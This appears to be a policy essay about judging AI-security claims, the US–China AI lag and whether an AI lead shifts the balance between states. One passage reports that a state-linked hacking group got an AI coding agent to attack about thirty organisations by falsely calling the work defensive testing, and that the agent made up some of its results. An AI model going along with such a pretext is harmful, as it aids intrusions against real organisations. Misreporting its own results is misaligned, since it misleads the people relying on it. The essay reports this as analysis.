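Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply that week, and cybersecurity shares rose. Cloudflare gained over 10%, and Anthropic, which had gone public only weeks before, rose more than 5% in early trading on Thursday. Most investors had only the same vague statements as everyone else, so an official would learn little about encryption from the prices.

Many readers assumed that the agencies meant the lattice papers, because those had come out two days earlier. This was conjecture at the time, and there were already reasons to doubt it. Matishak and Martin pointed out that the NSA had referred to "companies" in the plural and had left its lattice-based standards unchanged. The agencies could also have meant other work. In July Anthropic had published attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and on a weakened version of AES, the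 most common cipher for bulk data, though neither attack affected systems in use. The review group mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that build on a mathematical result from OpenAI.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs and were unrelated to the lattice papers. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the post-quantum standards didn't share these weaknesses and that there was no immediate threat to the public. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and neither they nor the agencies had named the affected systems.

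Since the companies' remedy is to move to post-quantum standards, the weaknesses are probably in older public-key methods such as RSA or elliptic curves. The companies didn't say whether they had found the same weaknesses. If they found the same ones, each has partly confirmed the other's work, and a third laboratory could probably find them too. If they found different ones, there may be more that neither has found.

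### A procedure for second-hand claims

An official can work through such a claim in four steps.

1. Find the first-hand source. For the Mythos claim this is the NSA's test report, which an official with the right clearance can request. One without it should at least read Warner's words in The Economist instead of a headline, and could ask other legislators whom Rudd briefed whether they remember the same thing. For the cryptography claim it is the mathematics that the companies gave the government. The joint statement of 5 December comes from people who have seen that mathematics, so it is a better source than an article about the NSA's warning, but it is still a summary by interested parties.

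2. Ask what was tested. The useful questions about Mythos are whether the systems were live, where the model started and how many systems it attacked. For an encryption method, an official needs to know whether the attack works at the key sizes people use, whether it needs a quantum computer, and how much computing it takes. Outsiders can answer all three for the lattice attack. They can answer none of them for the discoveries the agencies mentioned.

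3. Look for people with access and no stake. They are rare. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it’s a big deal", as Arab News reports. He had access, but his company sells internet security and its shares jumped that week. He also advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was compromised, which goes well beyond the agencies' statement. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician at Florida Atlantic University, seems to have had the opposite position. In Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, he called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare", but he was reacting to the announcement like any other reader. For the lattice papers, the review group came closest to having both qualities, although Anthropic had decided which of its members saw the work early.

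4. See whether officials and companies act as if they believe the claim. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are moving their own systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027, where they had previously planned to take several years. That will be expensive, so if they keep to it, they probably do believe the claim. The NSA's guidance suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change. The agency would hardly recommend that for its most sensitive networks if it thought anyone could already break RSA at that size.

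The fourth step is less useful for the Mythos claim. According to Tom's Hardware, the Financial Times reported in June that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to adapt the model for operations. This suggests the agency considered Mythos good at attacking other people's networks. Urgent repairs to the government's own classified networks would be better evidence for Rudd's claim, but the government would keep them secret.

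Before adding up the results, an official should also check whether the sources are independent. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and on 5 December the White House circulated their statement together with one from Clayton. Those statements therefore agreed partly because they were coordinated. The British government's assurance that there was "no imminent risk" to everyday encryption would be a second opinion only if it rested on the government's own analysis rather than on what Washington had told it.

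### The price of secrecy

Secrecy has an obvious benefit in both cases. A list of the systems Mythos entered, and how, would be very useful to foreign intelligence services. Even naming the weak encryption method could help a rival's mathematicians, because they would know where to look. Attackers can also move faster than defenders, who have to replace the method in millions of devices. But secrecy probably helps for only a limited time, since two companies have already found weaknesses separately and others may follow. It also depends on the companies' own security, and CBS News points out that thieves could steal the new methods.

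Mistakes last longer when outsiders cannot check a claim. Ten days passed between Warner's remarks and the clarification, which came from Joshi, a journalist, because the NSA said nothing. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft of the lattice work, reassured cryptocurrency owners before publication and later asked why Anthropic had left that to "random folks like me". Once Anthropic published the papers, specialists could point to what the attack would actually require, and most of the argument about immediate danger ended within a day. Nobody can settle the argument about the unnamed discoveries this way, because only the few people with access can find any error the companies or the agencies have made.

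Anthropic could publish the lattice papers safely because the attack doesn't work in practice, so officials can't demand the same openness about an attack that might work. But the government and companies could disclose more without helping attackers. The NSA could say whether Mythos attacked replicas and whether it started from inside the network. A company that could break RSA could prove it by publishing the prime factors of a large number chosen by someone else, which anyone could check by multiplying them. This would show that the company could break RSA but not how, and it would work only for an attack the company can carry out. For a weakness that is still theoretical, the government could give cleared academic cryptographers the full mathematics and let them publish a verdict. They would need to be free to say that the companies were wrong.

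## Estimating how far behind rival states are

A model that can break into company networks gives a state little advantage over a rival that has an equally good one. So once officials have decided how far to believe a company's claim, they need to know how soon another country could match the claimed capability. A country's lead is the time by which its best models are ahead of a rival's, and the rival's lag is that same length of time.

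The comparison is mostly with China. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one index. On that index, American developers have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has been as short as four months and as long as 14, so the average alone is a poor basis for planning.

### Where the evidence comes from

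The most reliable evidence comes from testing a rival's released models. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their strongest models, so testers can give them the same tasks as American models.

Analysts also count chips and data centres, because training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing. They can roughly estimate a site's size from satellite pictures of its cooling equipment and power supply. A site that draws 100 megawatts could run about 70,000 chips if each needs 1.4 kilowatts, cooling included. With this method, analysts miss any chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and can't tell how well engineers use the chips they have. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much computing to train GPT-5 as the Beijing company Moonshot AI used for Kimi K2.5. Kimi came out nearly six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it on the index.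 Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, but even if it is three times too high, an analyst who looked only at computing would probably have underrated Kimi.

In technical papers, developers describe their training methods and sometimes admit a model's shortcomings. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek conceded in its paper on V4 that the model was about three to six months behind the frontier. Job advertisements and researchers' moves between employers can also hint at what a laboratory will build next. But companies choose what to publish, and a military programme may publish nothing.

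Secret intelligence, such as intercepted messages and human sources, may be the only way to learn about a model its owner is hiding, but little of it becomes public. The 2025 Annual Threat Assessment, the US intelligence agencies' unclassified summary for Congress, judged that China almost certainly has a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. That judgement is about China's aims, so officials can't use it to estimate how many months behind China is.

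### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI's first evaluation of this kind, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. The American models did better on nearly all of them, with the largest leads in software engineering and cyber tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also reported that DeepSeek was behind on cost and security. CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, and found it weaker than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 at cyber and software tasks.

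The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 was the first of these evaluations to attract wide attention for estimating the lag in months. CAISI (2026) ran the model on nine benchmarks in five fields and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. Two of the benchmarks were not public, which guards against leaked answers.

To turn the scores into months, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

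p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI rescales the abilities so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, a gap of 460 points, or about 14 times the odds. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 should succeed about 7% of the time. On one that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, DeepSeek V4 should succeed about 88% of the time, so easy tests make the two look similar. CAISI then looked for when American models had reached DeepSeek V4's level. The closest match was GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

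In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered a newer open-weight model from another Beijing company. The model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers and tested the American ones with their outer layer of safeguards off. The table gives success rates or average scores from the assessment.

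| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% | 96% | 98% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% | 93% |
| Fixing faults in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 75% | 81% | 90% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, unpublished tasks (PortBench) | 44% | 42% | 78% | 80% |
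| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 39% | 71% | 66% |
| Turning known flaws into exploits (ExploitBench) | – | 21% | 41% | 57% |

The gap is negligible in mathematics, where everyone scores near the top of the scale, but large in hacking and in the unpublished programming test. A single figure for the lag averages these together, but the bottom half of the table matters more to a national security official.

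Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described Silicon Valley figures praising GLM-5.2 as a model that could match Claude Opus 4.8 at working as an agent. Z.ai itself placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. On PortBench, however, CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6.

Later that month Moonshot released Kimi K3, which NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports was the first Chinese model to top a popular coding leaderboard. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 of 32 on average on The Last Ones, the simulated company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution in none of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in about 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails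 frontier US models by a wide margin* reports average scores on that benchmark of 76.2% for the leading American models and 32% for Kimi K3.

Kimi K3 completed the range once in ten attempts. Mythos was the first model to do so, in April, so by that measure the lag was three months. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, about the same as Opus 4.6, which was released in February, so by that measure the lag was five months. For the hardest exploits, the lag was not yet known because Kimi K3 hadn't caught up. Kimi K3 therefore had at least three defensible lags within a single field, and UK AISI and CAISI called their results preliminary.

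### Why the estimates differ

Two other organisations have published comparable figures. In May, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind on cyber. CAISI has since stopped publishing, so the newest public figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which in October put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber.

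| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and best closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
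| UK AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and the closed frontier, cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and the closed frontier, cyber | 6–7 months |

Some of these estimates compare countries, and others compare open models with closed ones. The two comparisons are easy to confuse because the best open models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese. Epoch's estimates of a four-month lag for open models and a seven-month lag for China cover different models and different periods, so the difference between them doesn't show that China has narrowed the gap by three months.

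The choice of tests matters even more. CAISI estimated that V4 was eight months behind on CAISI's own tests, but only about two months behind based on DeepSeek's results on benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It warns that the gap can also be overstated, because testers often use outside companies to host Chinese models, and poor hosting can lower the scores. CAISI guarded against this by hosting V4 itself and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published results.

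UK AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier. On the cyber ranges, it matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier for cyber even when it was released, so DeepSeek's lag on long attacks was probably more than seven months. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so their true ability may be slightly higher.

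A small percentage gap in scores can still amount to a useful head start. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported in October that the performance gap had shrunk to around 3%. On Epoch's index, a gap of 8 points, about 5% of the leading models' scores, corresponded to four months. A lag measured in months can also understate the current gap in scores. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag as the time since any closed model first reached the same score. By that definition, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June with a score of 51, but the best closed model had by then reached 60.

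Whether the gap is growing or shrinking is harder to judge than its current size. UK AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. CAISI's chart in May showed the overall gap widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* countered that Artificial Analysis's index showed a steady gap, and suspected CAISI of a political agenda. CAISI says it chose its benchmarks in advance, which makes it less likely that they were picked to favor American models. UK AISI cautioned that its result didn't predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 had made in April. A reasonable central estimate of the cyber gap for late 2026 is about six months, and a cautious figure for planning is four months.

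### Models nobody has released

All these figures come from models that outsiders can use or that a developer has agreed to let them test. None measures what a Chinese laboratory is keeping to itself, or what the People's Liberation Army has built on secret data. Both sides may hold models back, and the effect on the estimate depends on who holds them longer:

true lag = measured lag + American delay before release − Chinese delay before release

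If the measured lag between public releases is six months, and American companies hold models for three months before release while Chinese companies hold them for one, the true lag is eight months. If the delays are reversed, the true lag is four months. Officials can learn the American delay from the companies, but they need intelligence to learn the Chinese one.

A military model might also never appear on a general benchmark. An army could take an open-weight model that is six months behind and train it on the army's own records of foreign networks. The resulting model might be better at attacking those networks than anything an American company sells. Published estimates of the lag are therefore a better guide to what criminals and small states will soon have than to what China's best hackers have now.

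### How a lead shrinks

A rival can catch up by doing its own research, but it also has four shortcuts.

The fastest way for a rival state to catch up is to steal a model's weights, which would eliminate its lag on that model. Spies can also steal ideas. In October 2026, authorities made an arrest over a recording device at OpenAI. Officials have not called the case state-sponsored, so it isn't evidence of Chinese espionage, but it does illustrate a weakness that computer security can't fix. Researchers may discuss a new training method aloud long before anyone writes it down, and a capable laboratory might need only the method, not the weights.

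A second shortcut is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the good answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, few enough to look like ordinary use.

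Researchers disagree about how much distillation helps. *GLM-5.3*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, says that Chinese laboratories could distill at scale but doesn't present this as the main reason they keep up. The Decoder's article on Kimi K3 suggests that distillation may explain that model's weakness at exploits. This may be because the public versions of American models refuse most requests for exploits, so a laboratory copying them can collect many examples of ordinary programming but few of exploits. If so, safeguards meant to stop criminals also slow down rival states.

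Chip smuggling gives a rival more computing power than export controls are supposed to allow. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's advanced chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, a small fraction of the number in a frontier data centre. The total smuggled could be larger, because prosecutors can count only what they discover.

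The easiest way for rivals to catch up is to use what companies publish. Competitors learn that a goal is reachable when companies announce what their models can do, and anyone can copy the methods that company researchers publish. Companies that release model weights give away even more, although in 2026 most of the benefit from open weights has gone from China to everyone else.

The American lead could also grow. Ahmed (2026) argues in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months as Washington closes loopholes in chip rental and American companies get better at blocking distillation. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that American companies are using their own models to speed up the next ones. Both are forecasts that a theft could invalidate in a day.

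### How much time a lead gives defenders

UK AISI treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar models are available to anyone without safeguards. The time to spare is what remains after the work is done:

time to spare = lag − government review − patching

Suppose a company finishes a model and an open-weight rival matches it four to seven months later. The government reviews the model for one month before defenders get it. Assuming defenders then need three months to patch the flaws the model finds, they have zero to three months to spare (4 − 1 − 3 = 0 and 7 − 1 − 3 = 3).

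The result is sensitive to both assumptions. Published lags are measured from one release to another, so a review that ends before the American release uses up none of the lag, and defenders have one to four months to spare. If the one-month review does count against the lag and patching takes four and a half months, about the 135 days Anthropic allows before it publishes a flaw's details, defenders finish anywhere from six weeks too late to six weeks early.

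A software maker's fix also doesn't protect people who haven't installed it. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned public Firefox security fixes that hadn't yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers can learn from a fix, so the danger may begin during the patching period instead of after it. Open models are cheap for longer attacks too. UK AISI estimated that a full-length run on its range cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.6, so an attacker with a weaker model can afford many more attempts.

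### The missile gap, and the opposite mistake

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. In August 1958 US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 such missiles in 1961, or in 1962 at the latest. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, but the true number was about four.

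The analysts had largely inferred what the Soviets would build from what Soviet factories could build. The highest figures came from the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers. As late as June 1961 it estimated that the Soviets had about 120 launchers, while the Army and the Navy thought there were only a few. Those two services competed with the Air Force for money, so they had an interest in a low estimate, but they turned out to be right. Missile and aircraft makers stood to sell more if the Air Force won the argument. Photographs from the Corona satellites settled it by letting analysts count launchers instead of estimating production. Documents that Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer, was passing to the West also helped.

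Estimating China's AI from its chips repeats the reasoning of 1958, while testing a downloaded model is closer to looking at a photograph. The interests involved are also similar to those in 1958. After Kimi K3's release, David Sacks argued that the United States couldn't afford to slow AI development with excessive regulation, a conclusion that suits AI companies and their investors. A large gap also serves some interests, since CAISI's parent department administers the chip export controls, which look successful if China is far behind. These interests don't show that an estimate is wrong, but an official should ask who would lose money or authority if the figure were half as large.

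Officials and investors made the opposite mistake with DeepSeek. In January 2025 the company released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, about four months after OpenAI had previewed its first model of that kind. Many Americans had assumed that China was further behind, and their surprise cut the value of US technology companies by hundreds of billions of dollars. Some then overcorrected and concluded that the US had lost its lead, but CAISI's tests in September 2025 contradicted that. Analysts could have had warning without any spying, because DeepSeek had put a preview of R1 online for anyone to try in November 2024.

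## Judging whether a lead would change the balance between states

A six-month lead in AI models gives a state no power by itself. To judge what the lead is worth, an official has to follow the capability through five steps:

1. Capability: the model can do the task in a test.
2. Working system: engineers connect the model to data, tools and secure computers, so that it can do the task in real conditions.
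3. Adoption: soldiers, spies or companies use the system routinely and change how they work to suit it.
4. Effect: an opponent loses something because of it, such as secrets, weapons or influence.
5. Persistence: the opponent adapts, and the effect survives.

Company announcements and government tests mostly cover capability, and a state can lose its lead at any later step, including when it organizes its forces to use the technology. Britain sent the first tanks into battle in 1916, and in 1940 France had at least as many tanks as Germany. But Germany had grouped its tanks into fast divisions linked by radio, and it defeated France in six weeks.

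### Four uses of a better model

In cyber operations, a state can turn a capability into an effect within weeks, because the model, the tools and the target are all software. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking group that it linked with high confidence to the Chinese state. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how the group built a system around Anthropic's own coding agent and got the agent to cooperate by falsely presenting the work as defensive testing. The agent then did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations and got into a few of them. It also made up some results, so the hackers had to check its output. Although China was behind in building models, America's lead gave no protection because the group used an American model.

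The effects of cyberattacks often don't last. The Stuxnet worm, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have built, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them.

In intelligence analysis, a model can translate intercepts and search satellite images far faster than people can, so a state with many satellites and intercepts gains more than a state with few. But speed helps only if slow analysis was the problem. In October 1973, Israeli analysts had seen Egyptian and Syrian forces massing and still judged war unlikely. An intelligence advantage can last longer than a cyber attack if the opponent doesn't notice it. British codebreakers read the German U-boats' messages until February 1942, when the U-boats added a fourth rotor to their Enigma machines. It took the codebreakers ten months to read the messages again.

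Weapons research takes longer because somebody has to build and test whatever the model designs. Roughly nine-tenths of the Manhattan Project's money went to plants that produced uranium and plutonium, so even a perfect bomb designer would have saved the Americans only a small part of the cost. The bomb also gave them less power than they might have expected. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin during the four years when only the United States had atomic bombs.

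Economic growth is the slowest route to power but possibly the most important. If AI adds one percentage point a year to a country's growth, its economy will be about 10% larger after a decade than it would have been without AI. If AI adds ten points, the economy will be about two and a half times as large. So far the effect looks small. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect from AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

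### Attack and defence with the same model

A model that finds software flaws is equally useful to someone who wants to exploit them and someone who wants to fix them. Defenders have the advantage of being able to use the source code and test a product before releasing it. But they have to write a fix and install it on every machine, while an attacker needs only one machine that still lacks it. The outcome depends on who has the model first and how fast fixes spread.

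Suppose defenders get a model L months before attackers do, and need d months to write the fixes. If half the remaining unprotected machines install the fix every h months, the share still exposed when the attackers get the model is:

(1/2)^((L − d)/h)

The table assumes that writing the fixes takes three months. The installation speeds are illustrative.

| Machines | Time for half of those left to install the fix | Still exposed if attackers are 4 months behind | Still exposed if attackers are 6 months behind |
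|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsers | 1 week | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| Office computers | 1 month | 50% | 13% |
| Industrial controllers | 1 year | 94% | 84% |

Two extra months of lead make a great difference to browsers and office computers but hardly any to power stations and waterworks. A country with the world's best models may therefore still be unable to use them to protect its electricity supply. The table also holds only if defenders use their head start. If an intelligence agency gets the model first and keeps the flaws secret for its own operations, the lead does not protect anyone at home.

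Companies can influence who gets a new capability first. In September Anthropic released one model with two levels of cyber safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This arrangement lets a company give defenders full use of a model while ordinary customers get a more restricted version, but the defenders' advantage lasts only until a rival builds or steals a similar model.

In the longer run, better models on both sides may favour the defender. If a program has 20 flaws and the defender fixes every one he finds, the attacker needs to find only one that the defender missed. If each side has a 50% chance of finding any given flaw, independently of the other, the attacker has a 99.7% chance of finding a way in. If both have a 99% chance, the attacker's chance drops to about 18%. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), call this pattern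 "offensive-then-defensive scaling", because extra effort on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. If both sides use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender further.

The calculation leaves out flaws that nobody can fix, such as those in equipment whose maker has gone out of business, and attacks that don't need a software flaw. Woodward and Rogoyski, like the NCSC, found that attackers still rely on familiar weaknesses, and they conclude that AI doesn't yet let attackers break into networks with sound basic security. That conclusion was reasonable given the evidence in August, but GPT-6 Astra's success on the better-defended Zero Energy range has since weakened it.

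Countries also differ in how much they have to lose from cyberattacks. The United States has a very large digital economy, and private companies run most of its infrastructure, so the government can't simply order them all to update their software. A rival with weaker models could still do the country serious harm. A better model probably increases America's ability to spy and sabotage more than its ability to keep others out of its own systems, at least for the next few years.

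### The argument for a decisive advantage

Some people expect a lead in advanced AI to give a state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this belief the "dominance doctrine". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and one of its best-known proponents, wrote that if AI progress accelerates rapidly, "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

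The argument has four premises:

1. AI that speeds up AI research turns a lead of months into a large gap in capability.
2. The leading state turns that gap into usable means before its rivals catch up.
3. Those means defeat the rivals' deterrents, including their nuclear forces.
4. The rivals can't stop this in time.

All four have to be true, so an official who finds one of them implausible can reject the conclusion without settling the others.

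### Whether a lead of months grows

Until the autumn of 2026, most of the evidence that AI was speeding up AI research came from companies, and some of it was weak. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021–2025, but a company can ship a lot of code without improving its models much.

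Anthropic had also set itself a threshold, the point at which AI lets the company make two years' progress in one. In July, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed that threshold and was "not close" to replacing the company's researchers. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, from 80,000 Hours, reports that the company took the same view of its models in its August risk report.

METR then spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's confidential data and published its conclusions on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, the company's models had been improving at about 1.9 times the earlier rate on its version of Epoch AI's capability index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate of the speed-up was between 1.3 and 3 times. Faster growth in training compute did not cause it. CNA's *Anthropic's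 models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* adds that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI, though it called this figure uncertain. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR has disagreed with the company before, however. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

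Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from METR's figures that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. For an official weighing the balance between states, whether the figure will keep rising matters much more than whether its true value is 1.9 or 2.

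Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, six months later. If the leader's speed of progress doubles once, the rival's will double six months afterwards. By then, the gap in capability will have grown from six months' progress at the old speed to a year's, and it will stop growing. If the leader's speed instead keeps doubling every six months, then after 18 months the same six-month lag will equal four years of progress at the old speed.

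Cunningham and colleagues work out when progress would keep speeding up without any growth in staff or computing. They multiply three quantities: how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows, how much research effort grows when models get better, and how much models get better when algorithms improve. Progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than one. They estimate that the first is about 1 and the last about 6.5, so the threshold is:

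1 × r × 6.5 > 1, or r > 0.15

Here r is the growth in research effort for each extra point on Epoch AI's index. In the spring, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, after the company's models had gained 16 points. The economists doubt this figure, but even if it is right, r is only about 9% a point, below the required 15%. They expect this return to increase, though, and two of them wrote in a note published by METR (2026) that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

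METR's findings suggest how close Anthropic may now be to the threshold. Staff using its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the new model scores six points higher than Mythos 5, that doubling is a productivity gain of about 12% per point. If it scores only four points higher, the gain is 19% per point, which is past the threshold. Both figures are probably too high, because they come from informal polls and because researchers also need computing power for experiments, which AI assistance doesn't supply. An official with access to Anthropic should ask for the difference between the two models' scores and for better measurements of productivity than a poll.

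Fast progress doesn't prove that AI development has become self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that either can occur without the other, so a laboratory could also pass the critical point, where progress becomes self-amplifying, before anyone sees an acceleration. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that truly runaway growth would require the time between model generations to shrink rapidly towards zero. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, so its cycle may already be short, but training and testing a large model still take time.

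A Chinese laboratory with fewer chips could run fewer experiments and might get less of a speed-up from an equally good model. If so, its lag would grow in months as well as in capability. But a spy who stole the leader's newest model would give his country the speed-up too. METR's assessment is a reason to take seriously the premise that a small lead can grow large, but the evidence comes from one company, and most of it is secret.

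### Whether the leader can use its lead in time

Political scientists who study how technology spreads mostly doubt that inventing something first gives a state a lasting advantage. Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that a military innovation spreads slowly if it is expensive or forces an organisation to change how it works. Britain built the first modern aircraft carriers, but by 1941 the American and Japanese navies were better at using them.

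Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) makes a similar argument about whole economies. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries, but the United States overtook the other powers partly because it had many ordinary engineers who could put machinery to use across its economy. On this view, a country's supply of people who can apply AI matters more than whether its best model is six months ahead.

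The Cipher Brief applies this reasoning to the Pentagon, calling a lead of a few months effectively meaningless from a military standpoint because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Most military AI systems need an internet connection, which an enemy would try to cut early in a war. A system also needs clean data, secure computers and clear rules about who may authorise what. Politics can also interfere. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified American networks, but talks broke down with the Pentagon, which designated it a supply-chain risk, after it refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

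A simple sum shows how adoption can reverse a lead:

lead in use = lead in models + rival's adoption time − own adoption time

If the United States is six months ahead in models but takes 24 months to put one into service, and China takes 15, then China will be using the capability three months before the United States (6 + 15 = 21 months, compared with 24). If both can adopt a hacking tool in two months, the United States keeps its whole six-month lead. These adoption times are invented, but they illustrate why a lead may matter in cyber operations and not on the battlefield, since a few hundred specialists can start using a better hacking model without retraining an army.

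Those who expect a lead in AI to be decisive reply that AI, unlike past inventions, could help with its own adoption. A sufficiently capable system could write the software, train the staff and redesign the supply chain. This would certainly help with work done on computers, but AI could do much less to shorten the years it takes to build a shipyard or to persuade a general who doesn't trust the system.

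### Nuclear forces and the power to retaliate

Even if a state quickly turned its lead into weapons, a rival with nuclear weapons could still threaten to destroy its cities. Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after being hit first. In a 2025 Foreign Affairs article, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, and a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani examined whether AI could take that ability away. They think deterrence will probably hold but consider the question crucial. Their interviewer, Rodriguez, quotes their warning that a state whose AI undermined deterrence might have unrivaled power to coerce its enemies.

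The attacker would have to destroy the rival's submarines and mobile missiles, shoot down any missiles launched in response, or stop the order to retaliate from getting through.

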